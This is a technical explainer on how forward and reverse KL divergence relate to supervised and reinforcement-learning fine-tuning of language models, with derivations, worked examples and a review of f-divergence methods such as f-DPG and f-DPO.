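# Forward and reverse KL divergence in supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

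## What supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning minimise

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is the training that follows, and its two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses worth imitating, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In RL fine-tuning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring function gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a check, such as whether the final answer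 to a mathematics problem is correct.

Supervised and RL fine-tuning give models that behave differently, and a common explanation rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Because the measure is not symmetric, it can be minimised in two directions, which favour different compromises. Supervised fine-tuning minimises it in one direction, and RL fine-tuning with a suitable penalty minimises it in the other. In the first sentence of *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe supervised fine-tuning as "a mode-covering forward-KL objective" and RL as "a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective", and they prove in an appendix that the supervised loss and the penalised RL objective correspond to those two directions. The mathematics is sound, but it may not explain the behaviour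 of the trained models, because the two methods also have different target distributions and draw their training samples from different places, and either difference might be the explanation instead.

Given a prompt, a language model assigns every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. This makes the model a policy, the RL term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, with the prompt left implicit, and let π₀ be the reference policy, the model from which RL fine-tuning starts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model that supervised fine-tuning produced.

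### The two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over responses, with natural logarithms and a sum over all responses y,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is an average over samples from the first distribution, p. If p is a target and π the model, the forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), averages over samples from the target, and the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), averages over samples from the model.

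The forward and reverse KL can differ widely. Suppose the target gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL is 1.61, because half of the target's samples are the second response, and each of them contributes log 50, or 3.9. The reverse KL is 0.64, because nearly all of the model's samples are the first response, where the model's and target's probabilities differ by about a factor of two.

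The forward KL is infinite when the model gives zero probability to something the target produces, while the reverse KL is infinite when the model gives any probability to something the target never produces.

### The supervised loss is a forward KL plus a constant

Let d(y) be the distribution of demonstrated responses to a prompt. The supervised loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations under the model:

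L(π) = −Σ d(y) log π(y).

Training code computes this one token at a time, but the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the token losses add up to the loss on whole responses. Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL from d to π gives

KL(d ‖ π) = Σ d(y) log d(y) − Σ d(y) log π(y).

The first sum is minus the entropy of the demonstrations, H(d), which measures how varied they are. The second, with its minus sign, is the supervised loss. Hence

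L(π) = H(d) + KL(d ‖ π).

Training changes π but not d, so H(d) is constant and minimising the loss is the same as minimising the forward KL. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the identity in the same steps, and Jha and colleagues state it averaged over prompts. If demonstrators answer a question with response A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time, the entropy is 0.611, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. A model that gives each response probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so its forward KL is 0.082.

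The distribution d can be either the empirical distribution of the finite dataset or the distribution of responses in the population of demonstrators it was drawn from. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the empirical distribution in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If the dataset has one response per prompt, the entropy of that distribution given the prompt is zero, so the loss equals the forward KL and the exact minimiser would reproduce the training responses. Developers generally hope to approximate the population's distribution, of which the dataset is only a sample.

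### The penalised RL objective is a reverse KL to a tilted reference

An RL objective made of reward alone takes no account of what the model was like before. If a single response has the highest reward, the best policy under such an objective produces that response every time, a result that Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that a perfect reward function would not cure it. With a learned reward there is the further danger that the model exploits the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

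J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(y) is the reward, and β, a positive number, sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from π₀. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes token-level implementations in which the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while a penalty applies at every token, equal to β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Summing those differences over a response and averaging over samples from the model gives the KL in the formula.

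On its face J is a trade-off between two quantities. It is also a single divergence. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the reward-tilted policy. Taking logarithms, log πᵦ(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting that into the reverse KL from the model to πᵦ gives

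KL(π ‖ πᵦ) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/β) Σ π(y) r(y) + log Z.

The first two terms on the right are −J(π)/β. Rearranging,

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ πᵦ).

Z depends only on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β, so maximising penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the reward-tilted policy πᵦ. If the model can represent any distribution, πᵦ is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for any reward with an upper bound and any reference policy that gives every response non-zero probability. He also notes that the identity holds for each distribution separately, so reverse KL and penalised reward rank the members of any restricted family of models in the same order, whether or not the family includes πᵦ.

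An example with three possible responses illustrates the tilt. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A and B earn reward 1, C earns 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β), which is 7.389 for A and B and 1 for C, gives 4.433, 2.217 and 0.100. Dividing by their sum, Z = 6.750, gives the new probabilities 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. C loses most of its probability, while A remains exactly twice as probable as B because they have the same reward.

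The identity can be checked on other policies. The constant β log Z is 0.955.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | Penalty, β KL(π ‖ π₀) | Objective J | Reverse KL to the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.110 |
| A only: 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.255 | 0.745 | 0.420 |
| C removed: 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 1.000 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Reward-tilted: 0.657, 0.328, 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.030 | 0.955 | 0 |

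In every row, J is 0.955 minus half of the last column, up to rounding. The policy that always answers A has perfect reward but the lowest J of the four, below even the untouched reference. With the penalty in place and a model able to represent πᵦ, the formula implies that the objective favours πᵦ over a policy that gives only one good answer. This contradicts the explanation, sometimes given, that RL collapses onto one good answer because its objective rewards nothing else.

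Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning involves two reverse KLs. The designer subtracts the penalty divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), from the reward, and this helps define the target πᵦ. The fitting divergence, KL(π ‖ πᵦ), measures how far the policy is from that target, and training reduces it. A designer can replace either one with another member of the f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL, but replacing the penalty has a different effect from replacing the fitting divergence.

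The identity requires β to be positive, as Lambert states in *Lecture 10* of his course. He notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty towards a reference policy. πᵦ does not exist for such runs, so the identity does not apply to much of current RL, although people cite it to describe that work. Dymetman points out that without the penalty, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every distribution confined to correct answers is optimal, from one that repeats a single answer to one that keeps the reference's full variety. The training procedure determines which of these a run reaches, since the objective has no divergence term.

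### Covering and seeking

Forward KL is commonly described as mode-covering, meaning that a model that minimises it spreads probability over everything the target produces but also produces things the target does not. Reverse KL is commonly described as mode-seeking, meaning that a model that minimises it concentrates on part of what the target produces and drops the rest.

The smallest example that shows both divergences uses strings of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The target distribution produces 00 half the time and 11 the other half. The model must choose its two tokens independently, so it has only two parameters: the probability a that the first token is 1 and the probability b that the second is.

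The forward KL from target to model works out as

−log 2 − ½ log [a(1 − a) b(1 − b)],

which is smallest when a and b are both one half. The model then gives 0.25 to each of the four strings. It covers both of the target's strings, and half of its output consists of strings that the target never produces.

Under reverse KL, any probability on 01 or 10 makes the divergence infinite. An independent model can avoid both strings only by fixing its tokens, with a = b = 0 or a = b = 1, so it must put all its probability on 00 or all of it on 11. All of its output is then valid, but it misses half of the target. Both choices give the same divergence.

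Both minima equal log 2, about 0.693, so the size of the divergence does not show which of these failures is worse. That depends on what the model is for.

Descriptions of the two tendencies often overstate them a little. Jha and colleagues prove that the forward KL goes to infinity as the model's probability for any demonstrated set of responses goes to zero, and they describe this as an infinite penalty for omitting them. But the growth is only logarithmic. For a set that makes up 10% of the demonstrations, each further tenfold cut in the model's probability adds only about 0.23 to the loss, so a model can nearly drop a rare kind of response with a moderate increase in loss. Lambert's book explains mode-seeking by the fact that responses the model hardly ever produces contribute little to the reverse KL. This is true of their individual terms in the sum, but the probability taken from them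 has to go to other responses. If a model drops a share m of the target and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is log [1/(1 − m)]. This is 0.693 for dropping half the target and 0.015 for dropping C in the earlier example, which has a share of 0.015.

The target in the two-token example also differs from those that RL fine-tuning produces. A reward-tilted policy gives some probability to every string that the reference does, so it can make those strings improbable but not impossible. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the four strings 0.25, the reward is 1 for 00 and 11 and 0 for the others, and β = 0.25. The tilted policy then gives the two good strings 0.491 each and the two bad ones 0.009 each. For a model that chooses the two tokens independently, the forward-KL optimum is still 0.25 on every string, while reverse KL still favours one good string, giving it about 0.958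 and the other 0.0005. With β at 0.5 or above, however, the reverse-KL optimum is also 0.25 on every string. At β = 0.5, half the output of the best independent model is therefore bad under either direction of KL, even though the target gives good strings 88% of the probability. Reverse KL leads to concentration when, and only when, the target makes its preferred responses sufficiently more probable than the responses between them.

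### When direction matters

The two directions gave different optima only because the model's second token could not depend on its first. Without that restriction, the model can choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and then repeat it, which matches the target exactly. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target and positive otherwise, so they have the same optimum.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to correct their answers over several turns, gives the general result in Lemma 3. If the family of models contains the target, forward and reverse KL have the same minimisers. The direction of the KL can therefore change the optimum only if the family is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the target. Even then the two minimisers may coincide, as the case of β = 0.5 shows.

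How much the direction of the KL matters in practice depends on how far real language models are from their targets, which the identities don't determine. An ordinary language model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it, so it doesn't have the limitation in the example, but one finite set of weights must still serve every prompt. Korbak and colleagues observe that the model may be unable to represent the tilted policy, and Dymetman calls misspecification typical in practice. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of the distance from the target. That distance matters because Mu and colleagues also prove, for targets with finitely many possible responses, that the two directions nearly agree close to the target, with a gap that shrinks as the cube of the distance. For example, with a target of 0.5 and 0.5 and a model at 0.55 and 0.45, the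 forward KL is 0.00503 and the reverse KL is 0.00501.

Two objectives with the same optimum can still produce different models, because real training runs stop before reaching the optimum and can take different paths toward it.

### Different targets as well

Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(d ‖ π) and penalised RL minimises KL(π ‖ πᵦ), so they differ in both the order of the arguments and the target distribution. The target d is the distribution of the demonstrators' text, while πᵦ is the reference policy's own output distribution reweighted by reward. As a result, πᵦ gives zero probability to any output to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

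The second change, the change of target, is easy to overlook. Lambert's book uses the same symbol for the target in both derivations, explaining that it means the data distribution in one and the reward-optimal policy in the other, and then concludes that the two methods have fundamentally different objectives because one is forward and the other reverse. His lecture is clearer because it gives the data distribution its own symbol. Suppose that every demonstrator in the three-response example had written B. The target would then be 0, 1, 0 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.657, 0.328, 0.015 for RL. A model able to represent both targets would learn quite different distributions from the two methods because the targets differ, whichever direction of the divergence each method minimised.

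The KL direction and the target distribution can be chosen independently. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for approximating it, and cite Generative Distributional Control, a fine-tuning method that uses forward KL and obtains results comparable with penalised RL. Mu and colleagues derive a supervised loss directly from the reward-tilted policy. They draw responses from the reference policy, weight each one by exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and train on them as if they were demonstrations. In the three-response example, the weights are 1.09 for A and B and 0.15 for C, so C counts about a seventh as much as each of the others. This weighted supervised training has the same target as RL but minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

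## The case that the direction of the divergence explains the differences

No finite model matches its target on every prompt, and the divergence determines how heavily training penalizes each kind of error. Forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking, so supporters of this explanation expect supervised models to produce some responses that are unlikely under the target and RL models to omit some that are likely.

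Lambert, whose course and book give the current textbook version of the account, writes that under forward KL "the model must spread to cover everything", while under reverse KL a policy is "only penalized where it places mass, so it concentrates on high-reward modes". The account is attractive because it derives two opposite faults from the objectives, without reference to the dataset, the reward function or the training algorithm.

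### From approximate inference to text generation

The account began outside fine-tuning, in work on replacing a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one that a computer can handle. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) borrowed terms from Frey and colleagues, calling forward KL inclusive because it avoids false negatives (outcomes that the target produces and the approximation rules out) and reverse KL exclusive because it avoids false positives.

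One of Minka's cases is a lopsided version of the two-token example, in which two binary variables are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4. Under forward KL, the best approximation that treats them as independent gives 37.5% of its probability to the impossible unequal pairs. It also makes the more common valid pair nine times as probable as the other, when the true ratio is three, so covering both modes does not preserve their proportions. Reverse KL keeps only the more common pair. Minka also describes a target made of 100 identical bell curves in a row, for which the best single bell curve under reverse KL is only as wide as one of them. He did not conclude from these cases that one divergence is better in general, and wrote that "None of the approximations is inherently superior".

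*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi et al., 2016) applies both directions to models that produce text. Its method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), starts from a correct output, such as a human translation, and rewards every possible output according to its similarity to the correct one. The target gives each output a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ has the same role as β. This is a reward-tilted policy with a uniform reference. RAML samples outputs from this target and trains on them with the ordinary supervised loss, which minimises the forward KL. Norouzi and colleagues prove that RL with an entropy bonus has the same optimum but minimises the reverse KL.

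"Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction" (RAML) uses forward KL for "optimization convenience", not for coverage. RAML samples from a fixed target, while RL has to sample from a model that keeps changing and may seldom produce a rewarded output. The paper also shows that the gap between the two divergences is a difference of two variances. This gap shrinks as the temperature τ increases and the target becomes smoother, so the direction matters less at high τ.

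In a speech-recognition experiment, RAML cut the rate of wrongly recognised speech sounds from 22.2% to 19.9%. In English-to-French translation, it raised the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 36.5 to 36.9. RAML and the baseline in both experiments, ordinary maximum likelihood, each minimise a forward KL, so the gains are evidence for a softer target but don't test the effect of direction.

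Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, did compare forward-KL training with RL, using GPT-2 and the Generative Distributional Control method mentioned above. For a requirement such as containing the word "Paris", the target is GPT-2's own distribution restricted to texts that meet the requirement. Since nobody can sample from this target directly, the algorithm samples from a proposal model, at first GPT-2 itself, and weights each text by its target probability divided by its proposal probability. When the model in training gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it becomes the new proposal. Forward-KL training can therefore use a model's own samples instead of a fixed dataset.

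Khalifa and colleagues tested this method on 17 requirements against several RL baselines, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a reverse-KL penalty. PPO achieved slightly higher reward, but its output was less varied and its training much less stable. When the requirement was very positive text, two sentences made up about 80% of 10,000 samples from the PPO model, and one of them, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, appeared 4,418 times. Each forward-KL sample that they print for this requirement appeared once.

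The penalised objective does not favour repetition, even though the repetition looks like mode-seeking. The reward was 1 for texts that met the requirement and 0 for the rest, so the reward-tilted policy keeps the successful texts in the same relative proportions as GPT-2 does. Unless GPT-2 repeated that one sentence in nearly half of its very positive texts, the PPO model was far from its target. Reverse KL in a model unable to fit the target could have caused this, as could an unstable optimiser. The comparison also changed the target, because the penalised objective's target leaves some probability on texts that fail. The forward-KL models still produced some failing texts, as the direction account predicts. But incomplete training may be the reason, because the average success rate was still rising when training stopped at 30,000 steps.

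### Reward as evidence

Two papers from 2022 developed the identity behind the account's claim about RL. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) distinguish reward maximisation, which raises a score, from distribution matching, which defines a target distribution and fits the model to it. They prove that penalised RL is a case of both. Khalifa's forward-KL method is only distribution matching. Its update resembles an RL update whose reward is the target's unnormalised probability divided by the model's, but the expected value of that reward is the same for every policy that covers the target, so there is nothing to maximise.

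The other paper, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, starts from the distribution collapse described earlier, which even a tiny difference in reward can cause. Suppose two good answers earn rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the first answer. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, it gives them 50.5% and 49.5% of the time. Korbak and colleagues point out that perfect exploration of the possible responses would not prevent the collapse. They attribute the collapse to the objective, which treats a language model as a rule for choosing the best action, although developers also want it to model a varied distribution.

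On their reading, the penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, which means updating a prior distribution on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the reward-tilted policy is the posterior, the distribution after the update. The update works like a judge who sees responses drawn from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). In the earlier three-response example, the judge could accept A and B every time and C 13.5% of the time, or less often if β were smaller. By Bayes' rule, the accepted responses would have exactly the probabilities of the reward-tilted policy.

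A developer could sample from this posterior without training, by discarding the responses that the judge rejects. Penalised RL instead trains the model to approximate the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference when the approximation minimises the reverse KL, which connects RL fine-tuning to the overly narrow approximations that Minka describes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the Bayesian reading and restates the proof for an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through.

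Korbak and colleagues, however, conclude that penalised RL succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that RL without divergence minimisation degenerates, while forward-KL training, which is not RL, does about as well as penalised RL. They do not use the identity to argue that direction matters, and if their conclusion holds for the properties at issue here, the direction of the KL has little effect on those properties.

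### Predictions and the assumptions behind them

The account predicts that supervised fine-tuning will produce invalid output if the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the full variety of the demonstrations. Such a model blends the demonstrations and so gives probability to responses that no demonstrator would write. Having too few demonstrations can also cause invalid output, but this should fade as developers add more, whereas some of the invalid output caused by misspecification will remain however much data they add.

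For penalised RL, the account predicts that models drop valid answers. As before, this requires the model to be misspecified. It also requires β to be positive but small enough, as in the two-token example with rewards. Missing answers are evidence for this account only if the reward-tilted policy would have produced them. If the reward function scored those answers poorly, an exact fit to that policy would also make them rare.

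The third prediction is overconfidence, which follows from the narrowness of Minka's reverse-KL approximations. A model that drops some answers gives the remaining ones more probability than the target does. This prediction rests on the same assumptions as the previous one, and testing it requires comparing the model with the target rather than with the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 0.5. The target, which is the reward-tilted policy, then gives A 91.7% of the time. A model that matches this target exactly is much more certain of A than the reference policy was, even though it has dropped no answers. Only confidence above 91.7% could be due to the direction of the divergence.

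All three predictions describe the minimum of a divergence, so they also assume that training gets close to it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes RL with a KL penalty as approaching Bayesian inference as it converges. It adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping a run when its KL from the reference model reaches a threshold. The identity does not determine which policy a run stopped this way produces. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account, which describes the end of training, does not explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of that KL throughout RLHF training.

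### Training without a penalty

Many current RL runs lack the required positive KL penalty. Developers of early RLHF systems kept the model close to its reference. In the first application of RLHF to language models, a controller raised β when the KL exceeded a chosen value and lowered β when the KL fell below it. Lambert reports that developers later returned to a small fixed β and then removed the penalty from many recipes for reasoning models.

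For agents that use tools, the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient, β, to zero. Lambert also shows an unpenalised run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, in which reward rose over about a million episodes while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. He considers this run healthy, so dropping the penalty need not lead to runaway drift.

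Developers of agents now worry more about a different kind of drift, between the model that generated the samples and the model that is learning from them. The two can diverge when an agent takes twenty or more turns, or when the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities. Several recent methods ignore tokens on which the two models differ too much. This limits individual updates but does not keep the final policy close to a fixed reference, so it does not create a reward-tilted target.

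Lambert concedes that the reverse-KL identity therefore "does not apply to all RLVR results" (RL with verifiable rewards). The supervised half of the account is unaffected. For the RL half, Lambert instead argues that sampling from the current model biases RL towards solutions close to the original policy, even without a KL penalty. That may be true, but the result would then be due to the source of the samples rather than the direction of the divergence.

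### What would count against the account

The most direct test would train the same model towards the same target with each direction of KL, using the same source of samples and running both to convergence. The account would fail for that model if forward KL produced no more invalid output than reverse KL, and reverse KL dropped no more valid answers than forward KL. Another test is whether the gap between the two directions narrows as models grow, since a larger model should be able to fit a given target more closely. Finding that unpenalised RL loses variety in the same way as penalised RL would also count against the account, because the identity does not hold for unpenalised RL.

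A simple version of the account predicts that supervised fine-tuning should preserve a model's earlier abilities better than RL, because forward KL covers every mode. Lambert rejects this prediction. He says the intuition behind it assumes that the policy has a single mode, whereas language models have many.

Chan (2020), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, compared forward and reverse KL by training agents on small decision problems, control tasks and simple games, not language models. With both, he fitted the policy to a target in which an action's probability rose exponentially with its estimated value. He found few consistent differences when agents chose from a finite list of actions, but larger differences in stability and convergence when actions were continuous, such as how hard to push.

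Misspecification would explain this pattern. In Chan's small continuous problems, the policy was a single bell curve that could not match a target with two peaks, while in the discrete ones it had a separate score for each action and could match any target. A language model resembles the discrete case because it chooses each token from a finite vocabulary, but it uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may not be able to match every target. Chan's results are a reason to expect direction to have a small effect in language models, though they do not measure that effect.

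## Extending both objectives to f-divergences

A fair comparison of forward and reverse KL must change the divergence while keeping the target and the source of the samples the same. Objectives based on f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, allow this.

### The family and its members

Let f be a convex function on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence between a model π and a target p is

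D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ p(y) f(t), where t = π(y)/p(y).

The ratio t is 1 where the model gives a response its target probability, above 1 where the model gives it more, and below 1 where the model gives it less. If the target gives zero probability to some of the model's responses, the divergence includes an extra term equal to the model's total probability on those responses times the limit of f(t)/t as t goes to infinity. That limit is infinite for reverse KL and zero for forward KL.

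The last column of the table shows the value of each divergence for the earlier example, in which the target assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses and the model assigns them 0.99 and 0.01.

| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Derivative f′(t) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p ‖ π) | −log t | −1/t | 1.61 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p) | t log t | log t + 1 | 0.64 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | −½ below t = 1, ½ above | 0.49 |
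| Jensen–Shannon | t log[2t/(t + 1)] + log[2/(t + 1)] | log[2t/(t + 1)] | 0.39 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 2(t − 1) | 0.96 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Jensen–Shannon compares both distributions with their midpoint, and this generator gives twice its usual value. Both divergences are symmetric. For the other three, replacing f(t) with t f(1/t) swaps the two distributions, which turns −log t into t log t. The direction a generator gives therefore depends on which distribution is in the numerator of the ratio t, and papers differ on this.

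### Fitting and penalty

An f-divergence can replace either of the two reverse KLs in RL fine-tuning. If it replaces the fitting divergence, training minimises D_f(π ‖ p) for a fixed target p. Every f-divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The choice of f, like the direction of KL, can therefore change the optimum only if the model is misspecified.

If an f-divergence replaces the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, training maximises Σ π(y) r(y) − β D_f(π ‖ π₀). Changing f then changes the optimum, even for a model that can represent any distribution, because the penalty helps define the target distribution.

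Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, use an f-divergence in a third way. They modify group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more probable. Their variant estimates the divergence between the above-average and below-average responses, and training increases it. They prove that, with very many responses per prompt and suitable settings, average reward rises every round until the model gives only responses with the highest reward. A "reverse KL" version of this algorithm is largely unrelated to the reverse KL of penalised RL, since it compares above-average responses with below-average ones rather than a model with its target.

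### Fitting any target with any member

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, developed f-DPG, which fits a language model to any target whose probabilities the developer can compute up to a constant factor. It relies on a formula for the gradient. When the model's parameters change, the term for response y in the divergence changes by f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y), because the factor p(y) in front cancels the p(y) in the ratio. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

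∇D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y).

The standard policy gradient in RL has the same form, with the reward r(y) in place of f′ and the opposite sign because RL maximises. Therefore, −f′(π(y)/p(y)) acts as a reward, which Go and colleagues call a pseudo-reward. Unlike an ordinary reward, it changes as the model changes.

Two existing methods follow directly. For forward KL, the pseudo-reward is p(y)/π(y), which gives distributional policy gradients, the algorithm behind Khalifa's forward-KL experiments. For reverse KL with the reward-tilted policy as the target, it is

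r(y)/β − log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − log Z − 1.

The last two terms are the same for every response, and ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's samples, so these terms don't affect the expected gradient. Multiplying the rest by β gives r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], the usual reward in KL-penalised RL.

The pseudo-rewards also show how each divergence treats individual samples. The table adds a constant to each pseudo-reward so that it equals zero where the model and target agree. Go and colleagues did not test chi-squared, but the same formula applies to it.

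| Divergence | Target probability 10 times the model's | Target probability 0.01 times the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +9 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | +2.30 | −4.61 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +1.70 | −0.68 |
| Chi-squared | +1.8 | −198 |

Forward KL gives a large reward to a response that the model produces too rarely, but only a slight penalty to one that it produces a hundred times too often. Reverse KL penalizes the overproduced response more than it rewards the underproduced one. Jensen–Shannon gives moderate rewards and penalties, and under total variation their size doesn't depend on the size of the error.

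### What the f-DPG experiments found

With f-DPG, every divergence can be optimized with the same target, the same initial model and samples from the model being trained. This comes close to the direct test of direction described earlier. Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The models are now old, but the comparison is still unusually well controlled.

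In one task the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text was positive, and β was 0.1. The target therefore multiplied GPT-2's probability for each text by the tenth power of the classifier's probability. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive text, with low entropy and a large departure from GPT-2. It reached by far the lowest reverse KL but did badly on the other three divergences. The other three objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. Changing only the objective, with the same target and sample source, changed the variety of the text, as the direction account predicts.

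Forward KL fits the account less well. In tasks that required a particular word, the model trained on forward KL ended further from the target than models trained on the other divergences, even when Go and colleagues measured the distance by forward KL. No model in the same family can have a lower forward KL than the true minimiser, so these runs had not found it. Go and colleagues suspect that the high variance of the pseudo-reward is the cause. GPT-2 writes "Wikileaks" in about 8 of every million texts. If the target requires the word, the forward-KL pseudo-reward at the start of training is about 125,000 for a text that contains it and zero for any other. The corresponding Jensen–Shannon values are about 11 and −0.7.

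Variance may not fully explain the gap, since forward KL still did comparatively worse when larger batches reduced it. Either way, the problem comes from estimating forward KL with samples from a distribution other than the target, which requires importance weights. Supervised fine-tuning samples from the target and doesn't need these weights, so forward KL's poor results here are weak evidence about supervised models.

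Across tasks, reverse KL usually gave high alignment scores and low entropy, forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon fell between them. In the word tasks, however, reverse KL lowered the entropy, but there was no significant difference in diversity among the generated sentences. Total variation did poorly when the initial model was already close to the target, because its pseudo-reward jumps between −½ and ½ no matter how small the error is.

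The ranking on the positive-text task stayed the same as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. If misspecification caused the gap and larger models fit their targets better, the gap should have narrowed. But the target is a tilted version of the initial model, so it probably changed with model size too, and may have been no easier for the larger models to fit.

Go and colleagues tested the role of misspecification in an ablation where the target was a pretrained model with the same architecture as the model being trained, so an exact fit was possible. Reverse KL still caused entropy to fall sharply early on, but the model then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. Forward KL again lagged and had high variance. The low entropy in this case was therefore a stage of training, not a property of the optimum, although a run that stopped at the low point would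 have kept it. The ablation supports a weaker version of the direction account, in which the divergence affects the path of training as well as, or instead of, its endpoint.

### Changing the penalty and deriving DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, changed the penalty instead. Their method, f-DPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

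The derivation starts from penalised reward, with the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π₀(y) f(π(y)/π₀(y)) − λ[Σ π(y) − 1].

The multiplier λ enforces the condition. At the optimum, a small change in any one π(y) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to π(y) is zero, which gives

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ.

The reward of a response is thus a function of how much the optimal policy has raised or lowered its probability, plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. To learn from comparisons, f-DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response w to response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant λ cancels in the difference. Replacing the optimal policy with the model in training and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preference gives the loss for one pair:

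−log σ(β f′(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β f′(π(l)/π₀(l))).

With f(t) = t log t, the derivative is log t + 1 and the ones cancel, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]).

If the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses equal probability, the model being trained gives them 1.5 and 0.5 times that probability, and β is 0.1, then the difference inside σ is 0.1 log 3, or about 0.11. The loss is then about 0.64, slightly below its value of 0.69 at the start of training, when the two models are identical.

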